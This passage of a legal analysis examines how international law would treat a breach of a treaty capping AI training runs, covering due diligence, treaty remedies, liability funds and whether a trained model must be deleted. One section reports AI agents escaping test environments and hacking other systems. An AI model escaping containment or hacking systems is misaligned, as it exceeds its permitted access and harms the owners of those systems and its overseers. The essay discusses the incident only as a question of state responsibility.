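The opinion is less helpful on precaution. The International Court of Justice treated the principle as a guide to interpreting other rules and deciding how much diligence they require. Druzin and colleagues need it to play a larger role, although their case also rests on the right to life. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

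Human rights treaties are also limited by territory. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The ICJ has extended this protection to people abroad when the state exercises jurisdiction there, but in the climate opinion it declined to say when a state exercises such jurisdiction. State A may therefore owe no duties under the Covenant to people in State B whom D's model harms. This problem largely disappears when the risk is extinction, because extinction threatens State A's own population along with everyone else.

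The argument therefore fits the catastrophe that worries Druzin and colleagues better than it fits State B's claim. State B has lost $2 billion, and if the model emptied bank accounts and killed nobody, the right to life would not obviously cover the loss. Nor would a duty to regulate catastrophic risk require State A to stop at 10^27 operations or at any other number. A government with no rules at all for the most dangerous systems might breach that duty, but a government with weak rules could argue that they were adequate.

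### The dispute over a general duty of diligence

A broader duty would solve State B's problem, if it existed. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ referred to every state's obligation not to allow its territory knowingly "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Read literally, this could cover a data centre, because the wording is not limited to mines, ships or the sea.

Kenny argues instead that diligence is a way of performing a duty that some other rule creates, so a claimant must first find that rule. On Kenny's reading, Albania's duty depended on Britain's right of innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass peacefully through a state's coastal waters. In the later cases, Uruguay's duties came from a 1975 river treaty and the customary rule against transboundary environmental harm, and Serbia's came from the Genocide Convention. In the genocide case, the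 Court said that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another, and that it was not laying down general law for all such duties.

This is probably the better account of what the Court has done, but the Corfu Channel sentence may still apply outside the sea. Ridings thinks the ICJ appears to have regarded it as a duty in its own right, and reports that many states use the same words when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace. But Ridings also asks which specific rights would trigger such a duty. Even on the broader reading, State B would have to name a right of its own that D's model had infringed, and financial loss in State B would not be enough to identify one. The two accounts therefore differ less in practice than they first appear to.

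The dispute is most developed over hacking. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that a state should not knowingly let anyone commit internationally wrongful acts by computer from its territory. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, recounts how the experts explained the norm in their 2021 report. They said that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or another state has notified it in good faith, and that the norm does not require it to monitor everything on its networks.

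Some states, too, think a binding rule exists. But *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, an article on how existing international law applies in cyberspace, reports that Argentina, Israel and the United Kingdom have explicitly rejected one, that New Zealand has seriously questioned it, and that most states had not yet expressed a view on how international law applies there. Kenny finds too little state practice and legal conviction so far to support a customary rule, and describes scholars who nevertheless assert a binding duty as trying to fill what they see as a dangerous gap. The need for a rule is a good reason to negotiate one, but it does not show that states have accepted one.

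There is even less state practice on AI than on hacking. If states have resisted a binding duty of diligence over cyber operations after years of UN discussion, they are unlikely to have accepted one over AI training. Someone could reply that AI poses larger risks, and that regulating a few very large data centres, which governments already know how to do, is less of a burden than policing every network. That is a sensible argument for creating a new rule. State B's claim is much easier under the treaty in the example because the treaty obliges State A to inspect, which completely answers Kenny's objection.

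A minority of scholars would move diligence out of the primary rules. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, notes that the Commission treated diligence as a possible secondary rule in its early work on the ILC Articles, although the final text has no provision on it. If diligence were a secondary rule, it could matter even where the primary rule didn't mention it. State A might then try to argue in version 1 as well that it had taken due care, which would weaken the strict rule that makes the first view attractive. The ICJ's climate opinion points the other way, since the Court used diligence to decide whether a state had performed its primary obligation.

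### The International Law Commission's work in 2026

The International Law Commission has begun to study the question but has not answered it. It added due diligence to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Ridings, whose first report is dated 4 March 2026. According to the Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), the report surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later work.

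Ridings introduced the report on 29 June, members debated it from 30 June to 6 July, and Ridings summed up on 7 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The Commission sent no draft provisions on diligence to its drafting committee. In the same session, members referred ten of the 18 draft articles in the first report on piracy for drafting, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026). Governments began to discuss the Commission's annual report in the UN General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October.

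In the July debate, Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether diligence is a primary obligation or a secondary rule, but noted that most states in the climate proceedings had linked it to primary obligations in one way or another. Environmental law has the most detailed practice, and Oyarzábal worried that the Commission might be unable to apply it to other fields without distorting it. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already abandoned a study group on diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing different fields.

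Oyarzábal suggested an arrangement that could be useful for AI. A broad rule against allowing harmful activities within a state's jurisdiction would be the foundation, a duty of prevention would develop that rule for a particular field, and diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had met its duty. Under this arrangement, environmental law already has its duty of prevention, but AI does not yet have one. Ridings has posed the larger question for a lecture, asking whether the ICJ allowed for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states or limited diligence to a standard attached to existing duties. The Commission does not meet again until 26 April 2027, and a completed text will take considerably longer.

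### Private AI agents that escaped their tests

The question already arises in practice with AI systems that break into other people's computers. In early December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that can carry out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions, got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

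Anthropic and OpenAI are private US companies. Unless the US government directed the relevant tests or later adopted the conduct, the hacking is not an act of the United States, and a state whose systems were harmed would have to complain about US supervision of the companies instead. The European investigations concern the companies' obligations under EU law and would not decide whether the United States owes anything to another state.

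Such a claim would struggle at the first step. No treaty required the United States to stop the agents, and the UN norm on cyber operations is voluntary. The norm also refers to internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's hacking is not normally one. The claimant would need to persuade a court that the Corfu Channel duty applies to computers and that the intrusion infringed one of the claimant's rights as a state.

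The case on the facts could be better, particularly if there is another escape. The government may have had no warning of the first one, but now that the companies have disclosed what happened, it would struggle to say that it could not foresee a similar failure. The US government can plainly regulate companies on its own territory, so the argument would depend on whether it then required safer test environments, checked them, and made companies report escapes quickly. To preserve its claim, an affected state could now send Washington a formal notice describing the intrusion and asking what measures the government intends to take.

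## Third view: an AI treaty should set its own consequences

The first two views differ over what State A did wrong, but both leave the consequences to the general rules. On the third view, the parties should write the consequences into the treaty. They would agree on a procedure for suspected violations, penalties that suit a training cap, and perhaps a limit on what a state can owe.

The general rules work best for a dispute between two states about something that has already happened. State B proves a breach, State A makes reparation, and a court may help if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Parties to a cap mainly want to stop a run before it ends, and for most of the run they will have suspicions rather than proof. The general rules provide no consequence for a suspicion, however well founded. Litigation is also slow. Bosnia waited almost fourteen years for judgment in its genocide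 case against Serbia, whereas D's run takes fifteen months.

Without a court, each injured state decides for itself whether there has been a breach and whether to retaliate, which is risky when rivals have nuclear weapons and incomplete evidence. Unlimited liability also discourages states from reporting breaches. Suppose State A's regulator is the first to discover D's run. If reporting it exposes State A to a $2 billion claim, the government has a strong reason to say nothing, though the other parties badly need to know. A treaty could reduce what a state owes if it reports promptly.

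These are good arguments for adding procedures to the general rules but weaker ones for replacing those rules. Negotiators who intend to do one could end up doing the other.

### When a treaty displaces the general rules

Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules of international law (lex specialis) govern the same matter. Special rules may cover whether a breach exists, what the responsible state owes, or how other states may respond, so a treaty can change most of the rules described so far. The International Law Commission notes that a treaty may define a state's conduct differently from the general rules on attribution, or prevent a state from relying on force majeure or necessity. The parties to a cap could agree, for example, that any run above 10^27 operations on a party's territory counts as that party's own act.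 State B would then not need to prove the ministry's order, and State A would be responsible for the run in both versions of the example.

A special rule displaces a general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. Dealing with the same subject is not enough. The Commission's example is Neumeister, a 1974 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. One article of the European Convention on Human Rights gave people a right to compensation for unlawful detention, while another provided for compensation more generally. The court held that the specific article did not prevail over the general one, because letting it prevail would have been incompatible with the Convention's aim.

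A treaty may displace one rule or nearly all of them. A clause ruling out restitution would leave the duty to pay compensation intact. Some treaties go much further and create what lawyers call a self-contained regime. The ICJ treated diplomatic law as one in the Tehran embassy case, where Iran accused American diplomats of spying. A host state can expel diplomats it suspects, and the Court held that Iran should have used that remedy instead of letting militants hold the Americans.

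The parties cannot authorise one another to violate a peremptory norm, and their obligations under the UN Charter prevail over any conflicting treaty. They also cannot reduce what they owe to states outside the treaty. If D's model had damaged such a state, it could not rely on the cap, but it could still rely on any other obligation State A owed it.

### What the Paris Agreement left in place

The ICJ applied this test in paragraphs 410 to 420 of its climate opinion. Some participants argued that the climate treaties alone, or mainly, determined the consequences of a breach. The Court had already found that these treaties did not exclude a state's other obligations to protect the climate, but it treated the consequences as a separate question. Under its 2007 genocide judgment, the rules on responsibility do not vary with the type of wrongful act unless states have clearly expressed a special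 rule. The Court therefore looked in the climate treaties for evidence that states intended one.

Article 8 of the Paris Agreement concerns "loss and damage" from climate change and encourages parties to cooperate through a joint mechanism. When they adopted the Agreement in 2015, the parties also decided that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The Court read this as confirming only that Article 8 does not deal with liability, although it looks like a waiver and some negotiators may have taken it for one. A state can still base a claim for compensation on the general rules, but not on Article 8.

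The Court reached the same result on Article 15, which creates a committee to help parties carry out the Agreement and promote compliance. The committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and it cannot settle disputes or provide remedies. In the Court's view, it therefore cannot determine whether a state is responsible. Article 24 allows parties to take disputes to the ICJ or to arbitration, under a clause borrowed from an earlier climate treaty. Since the clause names no special rules for deciding those disputes, the Court concluded that the general rules would apply. It also relied on declarations that several states made when joining the climate treaties, which affirmed that the general rules would continue to apply.

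This is bad news for a government that expects a gentle compliance committee to protect it from claims. If the treaty in the example had a committee like the one in Article 15, State B could attend its meetings, thank it for its work and still demand $2 billion from State A. Parties who want the committee's measures to be the only remedy have to provide for that expressly, for instance with this clause:

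*The measures in this Part are the only consequences of a breach of the cap.*

Parties who want to keep the general rules should add that the procedure operates "without prejudice" to them. After the climate opinion, leaving this phrase out would probably have the same effect, but State A could argue otherwise for years. The parties could also replace just one of the general rules. For example, a clause capping a state's liability at $500 million for a run it did not order would reduce State B's compensation in version 2. State A would still have to stop the breach, and it would still be fully liable in version 1.

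They should also say what happens if their procedure breaks down. A study group of the Commission concluded in 2006 that general law applies again when a special regime fails, but State A and State B could easily disagree about whether theirs had failed. A deadline would be simpler. If the treaty's committee had not decided within 60 days, for example, State B would regain all its rights under the general rules.

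### What existing treaties do about a breach

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one of the mildest procedures. A party that cannot comply despite genuine efforts may report itself. A committee of ten parties looks for an amicable solution, and the full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the Protocol. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out chlorofluorocarbons. They responded with funding and export restrictions, and Russia ended production in 2000. Parties can still use dispute settlement, so the procedure supplements the general rules.

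Such a procedure suits a state that wants to comply but cannot. If State A's regulator ignored the warnings because it had no engineers who could understand them, money and training might prevent another run. They would do little in version 1, where the ministry exceeded the cap on purpose.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is firmer. If a party ignores a request to correct a problem, the conference of all the parties may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty. The conference may recommend collective measures where a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, and in particularly grave cases it must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office after investigators had found that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons. Losing a vote was a minor penalty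 for a government that had used nerve gas on its own territory. Suspension from an AI treaty could be a heavier penalty if membership gave states something they needed, such as access to advanced chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies more heavily on the Security Council. Its inspectors report non-compliance, and its Board of Governors calls on the state to correct it and informs the Council. Under the standard agreement on nuclear inspections, the Board may also report a state when the Agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. A similar provision would be valuable under a training cap, because a state would gain little by locking inspectors out. The IAEA reported Iran in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. But the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, can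 veto sanctions, so referral might fail against either of them even if it worked against a small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has gone furthest in replacing the general rules. If a state loses a case and does not change the offending measure, the WTO can authorise the winner to withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value. The Commission cites the WTO's rules on certain remedies as an example of a treaty that allows only the consequences it specifies. Under those rules, compensation is a temporary substitute until the state withdraws its measure, and it covers only future conduct.

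An AI treaty that copied this system would be bad for State B. While D's run continued, State B might be able to suspend benefits to State A, but it might never recover the $2 billion. If D finished before the ruling, State A could say it had nothing left to withdraw. Equivalent retaliation would also give State C nothing, because it has no loss to measure. The WTO system also depends on a working court. Its Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments. A losing state could then hold up a ruling by appealing to a body with no judges.

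### The aviation council's ruling on flight MH17

A treaty body can also decide whether a state is responsible. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands complained about Russia to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council voted on 12 May 2025 that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations, and its reasoned decision is dated 30 June. According to ICAO (2025), this was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states.

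The Chicago Convention does not set out what a state owes for shooting down an airliner. Australia and the Netherlands asked the ICAO Council to order, and help with, negotiations between them and Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*. The Convention's penalties, reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, are better suited to regulating aviation than to securing reparation. Members must close their airspace to an airline that does not conform to a final decision, and the Assembly must suspend the voting power of a state in default.

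Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia argues that the Convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. In case that argument fails, it also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the conduct to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers. Under Article 86 of the Convention, an appeal suspends the decision. On 5 November 2026, more than twelve years after the crash, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the decision remained suspended and that the appeal had reached the merits, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

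Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the ICJ to re-examine both the facts and the law, which it has never done in an appeal from the Council. Foysal also argues that the Court should give the Council some deference, particularly on evidence, because otherwise the Council's proceedings would be little more than a rehearsal. A 2020 appeal lends some support to this view, since the Court saw no need to ask whether procedural irregularities should undo a legally correct decision.

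The same automatic suspension would be a serious problem in an AI treaty. If a council ordered State A to halt D's run and an appeal suspended the order, D could finish training long before the appeal ended. The Chicago Convention already exempts decisions about whether an airline is complying, which generally stay in force unless the appeal succeeds. An AI treaty should treat orders to halt a run the same way.

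Voting could be another difficulty. Members of the ICAO Council may not vote on disputes to which they are parties, which is fair but can leave too few voters. A decision needs a majority of all 36 members, so the Council cannot decide if 18 or more are parties. Russia brought a complaint under the same procedure against 37 states over airspace restrictions and sanctions, and *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that the case may test the Council's ability to approve a decision.

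### What draft AI agreements provide

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter cap than the one in the example. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and D's run would be 4,000 times that limit. Runs above 10^22 would require approval and monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task.

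The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues envisage responding to violations with ordinary pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting superintelligence projects if necessary. Article XI of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text of the agreement from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a dispute resolution process meant to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Abecassis has elsewhere described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, which is a fair description of its priorities, since a government that believes the alternative is extinction will worry less about who compensates State B.

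Some of this fits easily within Article 55. Parties can agree in advance that a violator will lose its access to chips, and can set a lower standard of proof for that than a court would require. But the UN Charter prohibits the use of force, including bombing a data centre, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and calling an air strike a protective action in a treaty does not change that. A state that never joined the agreement has not consented to any of these measures, including cyber sabotage.

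The executive council would also have trouble judging its founders. Suppose the United States and China were its only members. Under ICAO's rule that parties to a dispute cannot vote, nobody could vote if one accused the other. Without that rule, the accused state could block the decision. Adding members would help, and Scher and colleagues expect this to happen eventually, but an independent panel to establish the facts would help more. They acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

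*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper, contains a more modest set of responses. It describes six largely independent ways to check what AI chips are doing, from security features in the chips to interviews with staff. An appendix considers what to do when the checks produce suspicious but inconclusive evidence. Suppose that on day 30 of D's run a whistleblower reports that D plans to exceed the cap, and power readings seem to support this. The other parties would first ask State A to explain, perhaps in a permanent consultative commission of the kind used in arms control. They could then inspect D's site more intensively and, if doubts remained, use methods the treaty would not normally allow, such as reading D's code. In an extreme case they could demand that State A switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.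 They might also apply part of a penalty, to deter states from committing a large violation through a series of smaller, ambiguous ones.

A pause on day 30 would stop D at about 26 percent of the cap, but it would be expensive if D turned out to be innocent. At $2 an hour for each chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million for a month. The treaty should specify in advance who bears that cost. One model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that abuses its right to demand an inspection may have to pay some of the expense.

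These responses deal with uncertainty, so the parties would still need rules for a proven breach. But they fill a gap in the general rules, under which a state that punishes a suspected breach by breaking one of its own obligations acts unlawfully if the suspicion proves wrong. A partial penalty of that kind therefore needs a basis in the treaty. Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, and that verifiers could presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a substantive violation. That would greatly help State B with the missing order, because State A could not simply keep its ministry's files closed and wait for State B's claim to fail.

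### Civil liability and pooled funds

State B may care more about recovering $2 billion than about establishing that State A broke the law. Governments have made treaties to secure compensation in other dangerous industries. The nuclear liability conventions make a plant's operator pay for an accident without proof of fault, usually up to a limit, and require the operator to carry insurance. The oil pollution conventions impose similar duties on shipowners and add a fund financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Under a similar treaty for AI, State B's banks could claim from D or its insurer without proving that the ministry had ordered anything.

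*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines several such schemes as possible models for AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international no-fault programmes compensated people for vaccine injuries even in countries with weak courts. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear reactor operators bought roughly $50 million to $65 million of private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed further compensation above that amount.

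Tran is more doubtful about government backing for AI companies, because the companies could keep their profits while taxpayers bore the losses. A developer that expects the government to rescue it may also take more risks. According to Tran, few scholars support schemes that the state fully underwrites, unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. State A in version 1 fits that exception fairly well.

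A 1 percent levy on developers would be a useful supplement to insurance, but it would raise little from each run. At the same $2 an hour, a run that just reaches the cap costs about $556 million in computing, so the levy would collect about $5.6 million. The fund would need about 360 such runs to cover State B's loss. A party with more money would therefore have to guarantee both the fund and the insurance.

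A treaty could make the state itself liable. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object, or from whose territory someone launches it, must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was careful. Canada claimed about C$6 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its territory in 1978, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would make State A pay in both versions of the example, and nobody would have to decide how diligent its regulator had been. Drafters would have more trouble identifying the responsible state than they had with rockets, because developers in other countries may modify a model and run it on their own chips.

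The main danger is that State A's ministry could treat payment as permission to breach. If a fund or a liability limit were the only consequence, the ministry could add the expected cost to D's budget. A fund would also leave open how much a state that sponsors a developer should contribute. It would be safer to let State B collect quickly from the insurer and the fund, deduct that sum from what State A owes, and still require State A to stop the breach.

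### Whether softer procedures would weaken the cap

Critics can reasonably object that a state in breach would welcome most of these procedures. If the treaty gave State A 30 days to answer questions, allowed 60 days for an investigation and then took another 30 to arrange a vote, the process would last 120 days. D's site needs only 116 to reach the cap, so State A could order the run, cooperate at every stage and still get its model. If the procedure also displaced the general rules, State B would be worse off than with no procedure at all. Powerful states with leading developers would have good reason to negotiate for a slow procedure that displaced those rules.

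States still need careful procedures even if they make harsher threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, without waiting for a treaty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that such threats are unlikely to work unless the forbidden conduct is clear and others can detect it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat, so the argument is circular. A numerical cap with agreed inspections would provide much of the missing clarity. Questions and site visits would also give other states the evidence they need to justify stronger measures.

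The objection therefore counts heavily against slow or exclusive procedures. A faster treaty could require State A to admit inspectors within seven days of a credible warning, and to halt the run on the eighth day if it had not. If the warning came on day 30, D would stop at about 32 percent of the cap, and the parties could argue about the evidence while the chips were idle. State A would have to accept that rule before it was under any suspicion. The governments with the largest developers would lose the most from a mistaken halt and would have the most influence over the treaty's text.

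## Stopping the breach and undoing it after a model has been trained

A fast treaty procedure might stop D early in its training run. Without one, State B may learn of the run only after D has finished the model. The general rules then offer cessation, under Article 30(a), which ends a continuing breach, and restitution, under Article 35, which restores the situation that existed before the breach.

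Either cessation or restitution could require State A to delete the model, but State A would much rather face a claim for restitution, which it could refuse if the burden were out of all proportion to the benefit. According to the International Law Commission, no such limit applies to cessation.

The arbitrators in the Rainbow Warrior case held in 1990 that they could order cessation of a wrongful act only if the act was continuing and the rule it broke was still in force. France had taken its two officers off the island of Hao early, and New Zealand asked for an order sending them back to serve the rest of their three years. The arbitrators rejected New Zealand's argument that the officers' time in Paris should not count toward the three years. They refused the order because France's obligation had expired on 22 July 1989. The ICJ stated the same two conditions in paragraph 447 of its climate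 opinion.

The second condition could be a problem for a short treaty. Suppose the cap expires after three years and D starts its fifteen-month run at the beginning of the third year. For the last three months of the run, State B could no longer demand that State A stop it, although State A would still owe reparation for the breach before the expiry date. A right to withdraw at short notice would have a similar effect. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing that the cap continues to apply to any run that began while the treaty was in force.

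### Whether the breach ends when training stops

Article 14 distinguishes a completed breach from a continuing one. A completed breach occurs when the state performs the act, even if the effects last for years. A continuing breach lasts as long as the act continues and remains contrary to the obligation. For example, a state that unlawfully detains a foreign official is in breach until it releases the official. But when a state expropriates a factory by legal process, the Commission treats the taking as complete once ownership has passed, even though the former owner's loss continues.

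D's run crosses the cap after about 116 days and ends after about 463. In version 1, State A is in continuing breach for the 347 days in between, and it must withdraw the ministry's order and halt the run. By day 464 there is no run to halt. Whether the breach continues then depends on whether keeping the model is more like holding the official or having taken the factory.

State B's best argument is that the parties presumably capped training because they were worried about the models it produces. The Commission accepts that whether a breach is continuing depends partly on the obligation. It cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which treats a forced disappearance as continuing for as long as the victim is unaccounted for, even if the abduction took a few minutes. State B could argue that the breach caused by an unlawful training run likewise continues until the model no longer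 exists.

The wording of the treaty favours State A, however. Each party promised not to carry out a training run above the cap, and keeping a model is not a training run. If State C had trained a model of the same size a year before the treaty took effect, it could lawfully keep and use that model, so it is hard to read the same words as forbidding State A to keep its own. The Commission also insists that a breach continues only while the wrongful act itself continues, even if its effects last longer. A torture victim's pain, for example, may last for decades after the torture has ended. Under a treaty that bans only training, the breach therefore probably ends with the training, and the model is one of its effects.

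Developers usually keep training a finished model on new data or for new tasks. If the treaty counts all the training a model has ever received towards the cap, any further training of D's model breaks the treaty again. The Commission reads Article 30 as covering repeated violations as well as continuous ones, so State B could demand that State A stop these updates even though the original training is over. The model would slowly go out of date, but State A could still use it, and could train a smaller model on its answers (distillation), without exceeding the cap.

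### Treaties that ban possession or use

The result changes if the treaty bans possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its parties to retain chemical weapons as well as to produce them. Under a similar AI treaty, State A would be in continuing breach for as long as it kept the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Cessation would then require State A to delete the weights, and it could not object that deletion was too expensive.

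If the treaty bans only use, State A must switch the model off but may keep the weights in storage. State B would get quick relief, but State A could start using the model again within hours.

A ban on possession gives State B the strongest remedy but is the hardest to verify. A data centre's power use can reveal a large training run, but the finished weights are easy to hide. If D's model has five trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, it occupies ten terabytes and fits on one large hard drive. Negotiators could reasonably ban only large training runs, which they can detect. They could also combine the two rules by capping training and banning possession of any model trained above the cap. Inspectors would still concentrate on data centres, but once they had proved an unlawful run, the duty of cessation would require State A to delete the model.

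### Guarantees against another run

Deleting one model would not stop D from training another. D would still have its data centre, which could reach the cap again in 116 days. Under Article 30(b), State A must offer appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances require them. An assurance is normally a promise, while a guarantee involves something more, such as a preventive measure.

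The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case* (2001), which Germany brought against the United States. American authorities arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, and failed to tell them without delay about their right to contact a German consulate. Arizona executed both men in 1999, so nobody could restore the earlier situation, and Germany asked for assurances about future cases. The United States replied that it had already apologised, that formal assurances were unprecedented, and that it had taken extensive steps to make its officials comply.

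The International Court of Justice (2001) unanimously accepted the American commitment to carry out those steps as a sufficient general assurance. It also held, by fourteen votes to one, that if the United States repeated the breach and a German received a severe penalty, an apology would not be enough. The United States would have to allow a review of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing. The International Law Commission points out that the Court did not discuss the legal basis for such assurances.

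State A is in a worse position than the United States was. The American officials had neglected a duty, and their government could point to a programme for doing better. In version 1 the ministry ordered the breach, so another promise from the same ministry would be worth little. State B would probably ask for some or all of these guarantees:

- Inspection: inspectors stationed at D's site, with continuous records of what the chips are doing.
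- Licensing reform: a law that makes every large run subject to a licence, cancels any ministerial order for a run above the cap and allows a developer to refuse one.
- A limit on computing capacity: for example, no more than 25,000 chips at one site, which would need 463 days to reach the cap instead of 116.

A court might well require State A to show that it had adopted effective measures. It would be less likely to impose the chip limit, because the treaty restricts runs rather than chips and the Court in LaGrand left the choice of means to the United States. The Commission wrote Article 30(b) in flexible terms because some states had abused demands for guarantees in the past. State B would have a better chance of negotiating the chip limit, perhaps in return for accepting a lower payment.

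A court could also follow LaGrand in specifying what happens if State A breaks its promise. It might hold, for instance, that after a second unlawful run State A must suspend all training at the site until inspectors have examined it. That would be easier to enforce than a general promise to comply, because the parties would know what to check.

### Deleting the model as restitution

If the duty of cessation ended with the run, State B has to rely on restitution to get rid of the model. State A could reply that deletion is not restitution. Restitution usually means giving something back, as when the ICJ told Thailand in 1962 to return objects it had removed from a Cambodian temple, and D took no object from State B. On this argument, State A should help to restore the bank records that the model corrupted, and pay for whatever it cannot restore. Paragraph 451 of the climate opinion gives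 this argument some support, because its examples of restitution are rebuilding infrastructure and restoring ecosystems, which repair the damage but do not remove its source.

The Commission gives restitution a wider meaning, covering any action the responsible state needs to take to restore the situation that existed before its wrongful act. This can include repealing a law or annulling a decree. Before the training run, D had no such model and State B was not exposed to one, so deleting the model would restore that situation fairly exactly. Reading restitution to include deletion therefore seems better, although no international court appears to have ordered a state to delete a trained model.

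State A could offer to keep an early version of the model and delete every later one. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A checkpoint from day 115 would be the product of slightly less than 10^27 operations of training, which the treaty allows. In the Danube case, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia's construction works were only preparation, and that the breach began when it diverted the river. State A would say that D's first 115 days were preparation too.

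State B could try to invoke Article 15, which covers acts that are wrongful in aggregate, such as genocide and apartheid. Once enough of these acts have occurred, the breach extends back to the first of them. A cap on total operations is somewhat similar, and if Article 15 applied, the whole run would be unlawful from its first day. But the Commission had systematic policies in mind, and applying the article to a sum of computer operations would stretch it a long way. State A's offer might therefore be sufficient. It would also be less generous to D than it sounds, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is usually worse than a model that a developer planned to finish at that size, and D could not improve it much without crossing the cap again.

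Article 35 excuses restitution that is materially impossible, but D can erase its own copies of the model in an afternoon. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app maker, to delete models it had trained on users' photos. State A might have to pass a law or compensate D before it could seize the weights, but the International Law Commission does not count legal, political or administrative obstacles as material impossibility.

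The exception for a disproportionate burden is more promising. At $2 an hour for each chip, the computing for D's run cost about $2.2 billion. State A could argue that deletion would destroy an asset of that value, with little benefit to State B if D had since repaired whatever caused the damage. But the Commission requires the disproportion to be grave and resolves doubtful cases in favor of the injured state. The injured state also always prevails if refusing restitution would endanger its political independence or economic stability. State B would say that it wants the risk removed, which money cannot do.

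State B's argument is probably stronger, at least while the model remains dangerous. A state should not get a better defence by spending more on its breach. State A's case could be stronger if its hospitals had come to depend on the model, but even then, allowing a few months to replace it would solve most of the problem.

In any case, State B should ask for the weights to be sealed first and deleted only once the experts have finished testing them. The model is also evidence, and State B may need those tests to prove that it caused the $2 billion of damage.

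### Copies and knowledge that State A cannot recall

The closest precedent for recalling copies is a dispute over legal papers. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste, which was in arbitration with Australia over a treaty on the Timor Sea, and took documents and electronic data. In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice for the return of the material and the destruction "beyond recovery" of every copy, including any that Australia had passed to others. It also asked for a list of the copies and of the people who had seen them.

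The International Court of Justice ordered Australia only to keep the material and any copies under seal until further notice, according to a later order of the Court. In 2015 it authorised Australia to return everything, still sealed, under the supervision of a Timorese representative. Timor-Leste dropped the case that June, so the Court never ruled on the request for destruction.

The request is still a useful model for State B, which could ask for a list of every copy of D's weights and everyone who had access to them, and then for supervised deletion. The list matters more than the deletion, because an inspector who watches D erase one drive can't tell whether there is a copy on another. Chip records, network logs and interviews with engineers would help, but no inspection could prove that every copy was gone.

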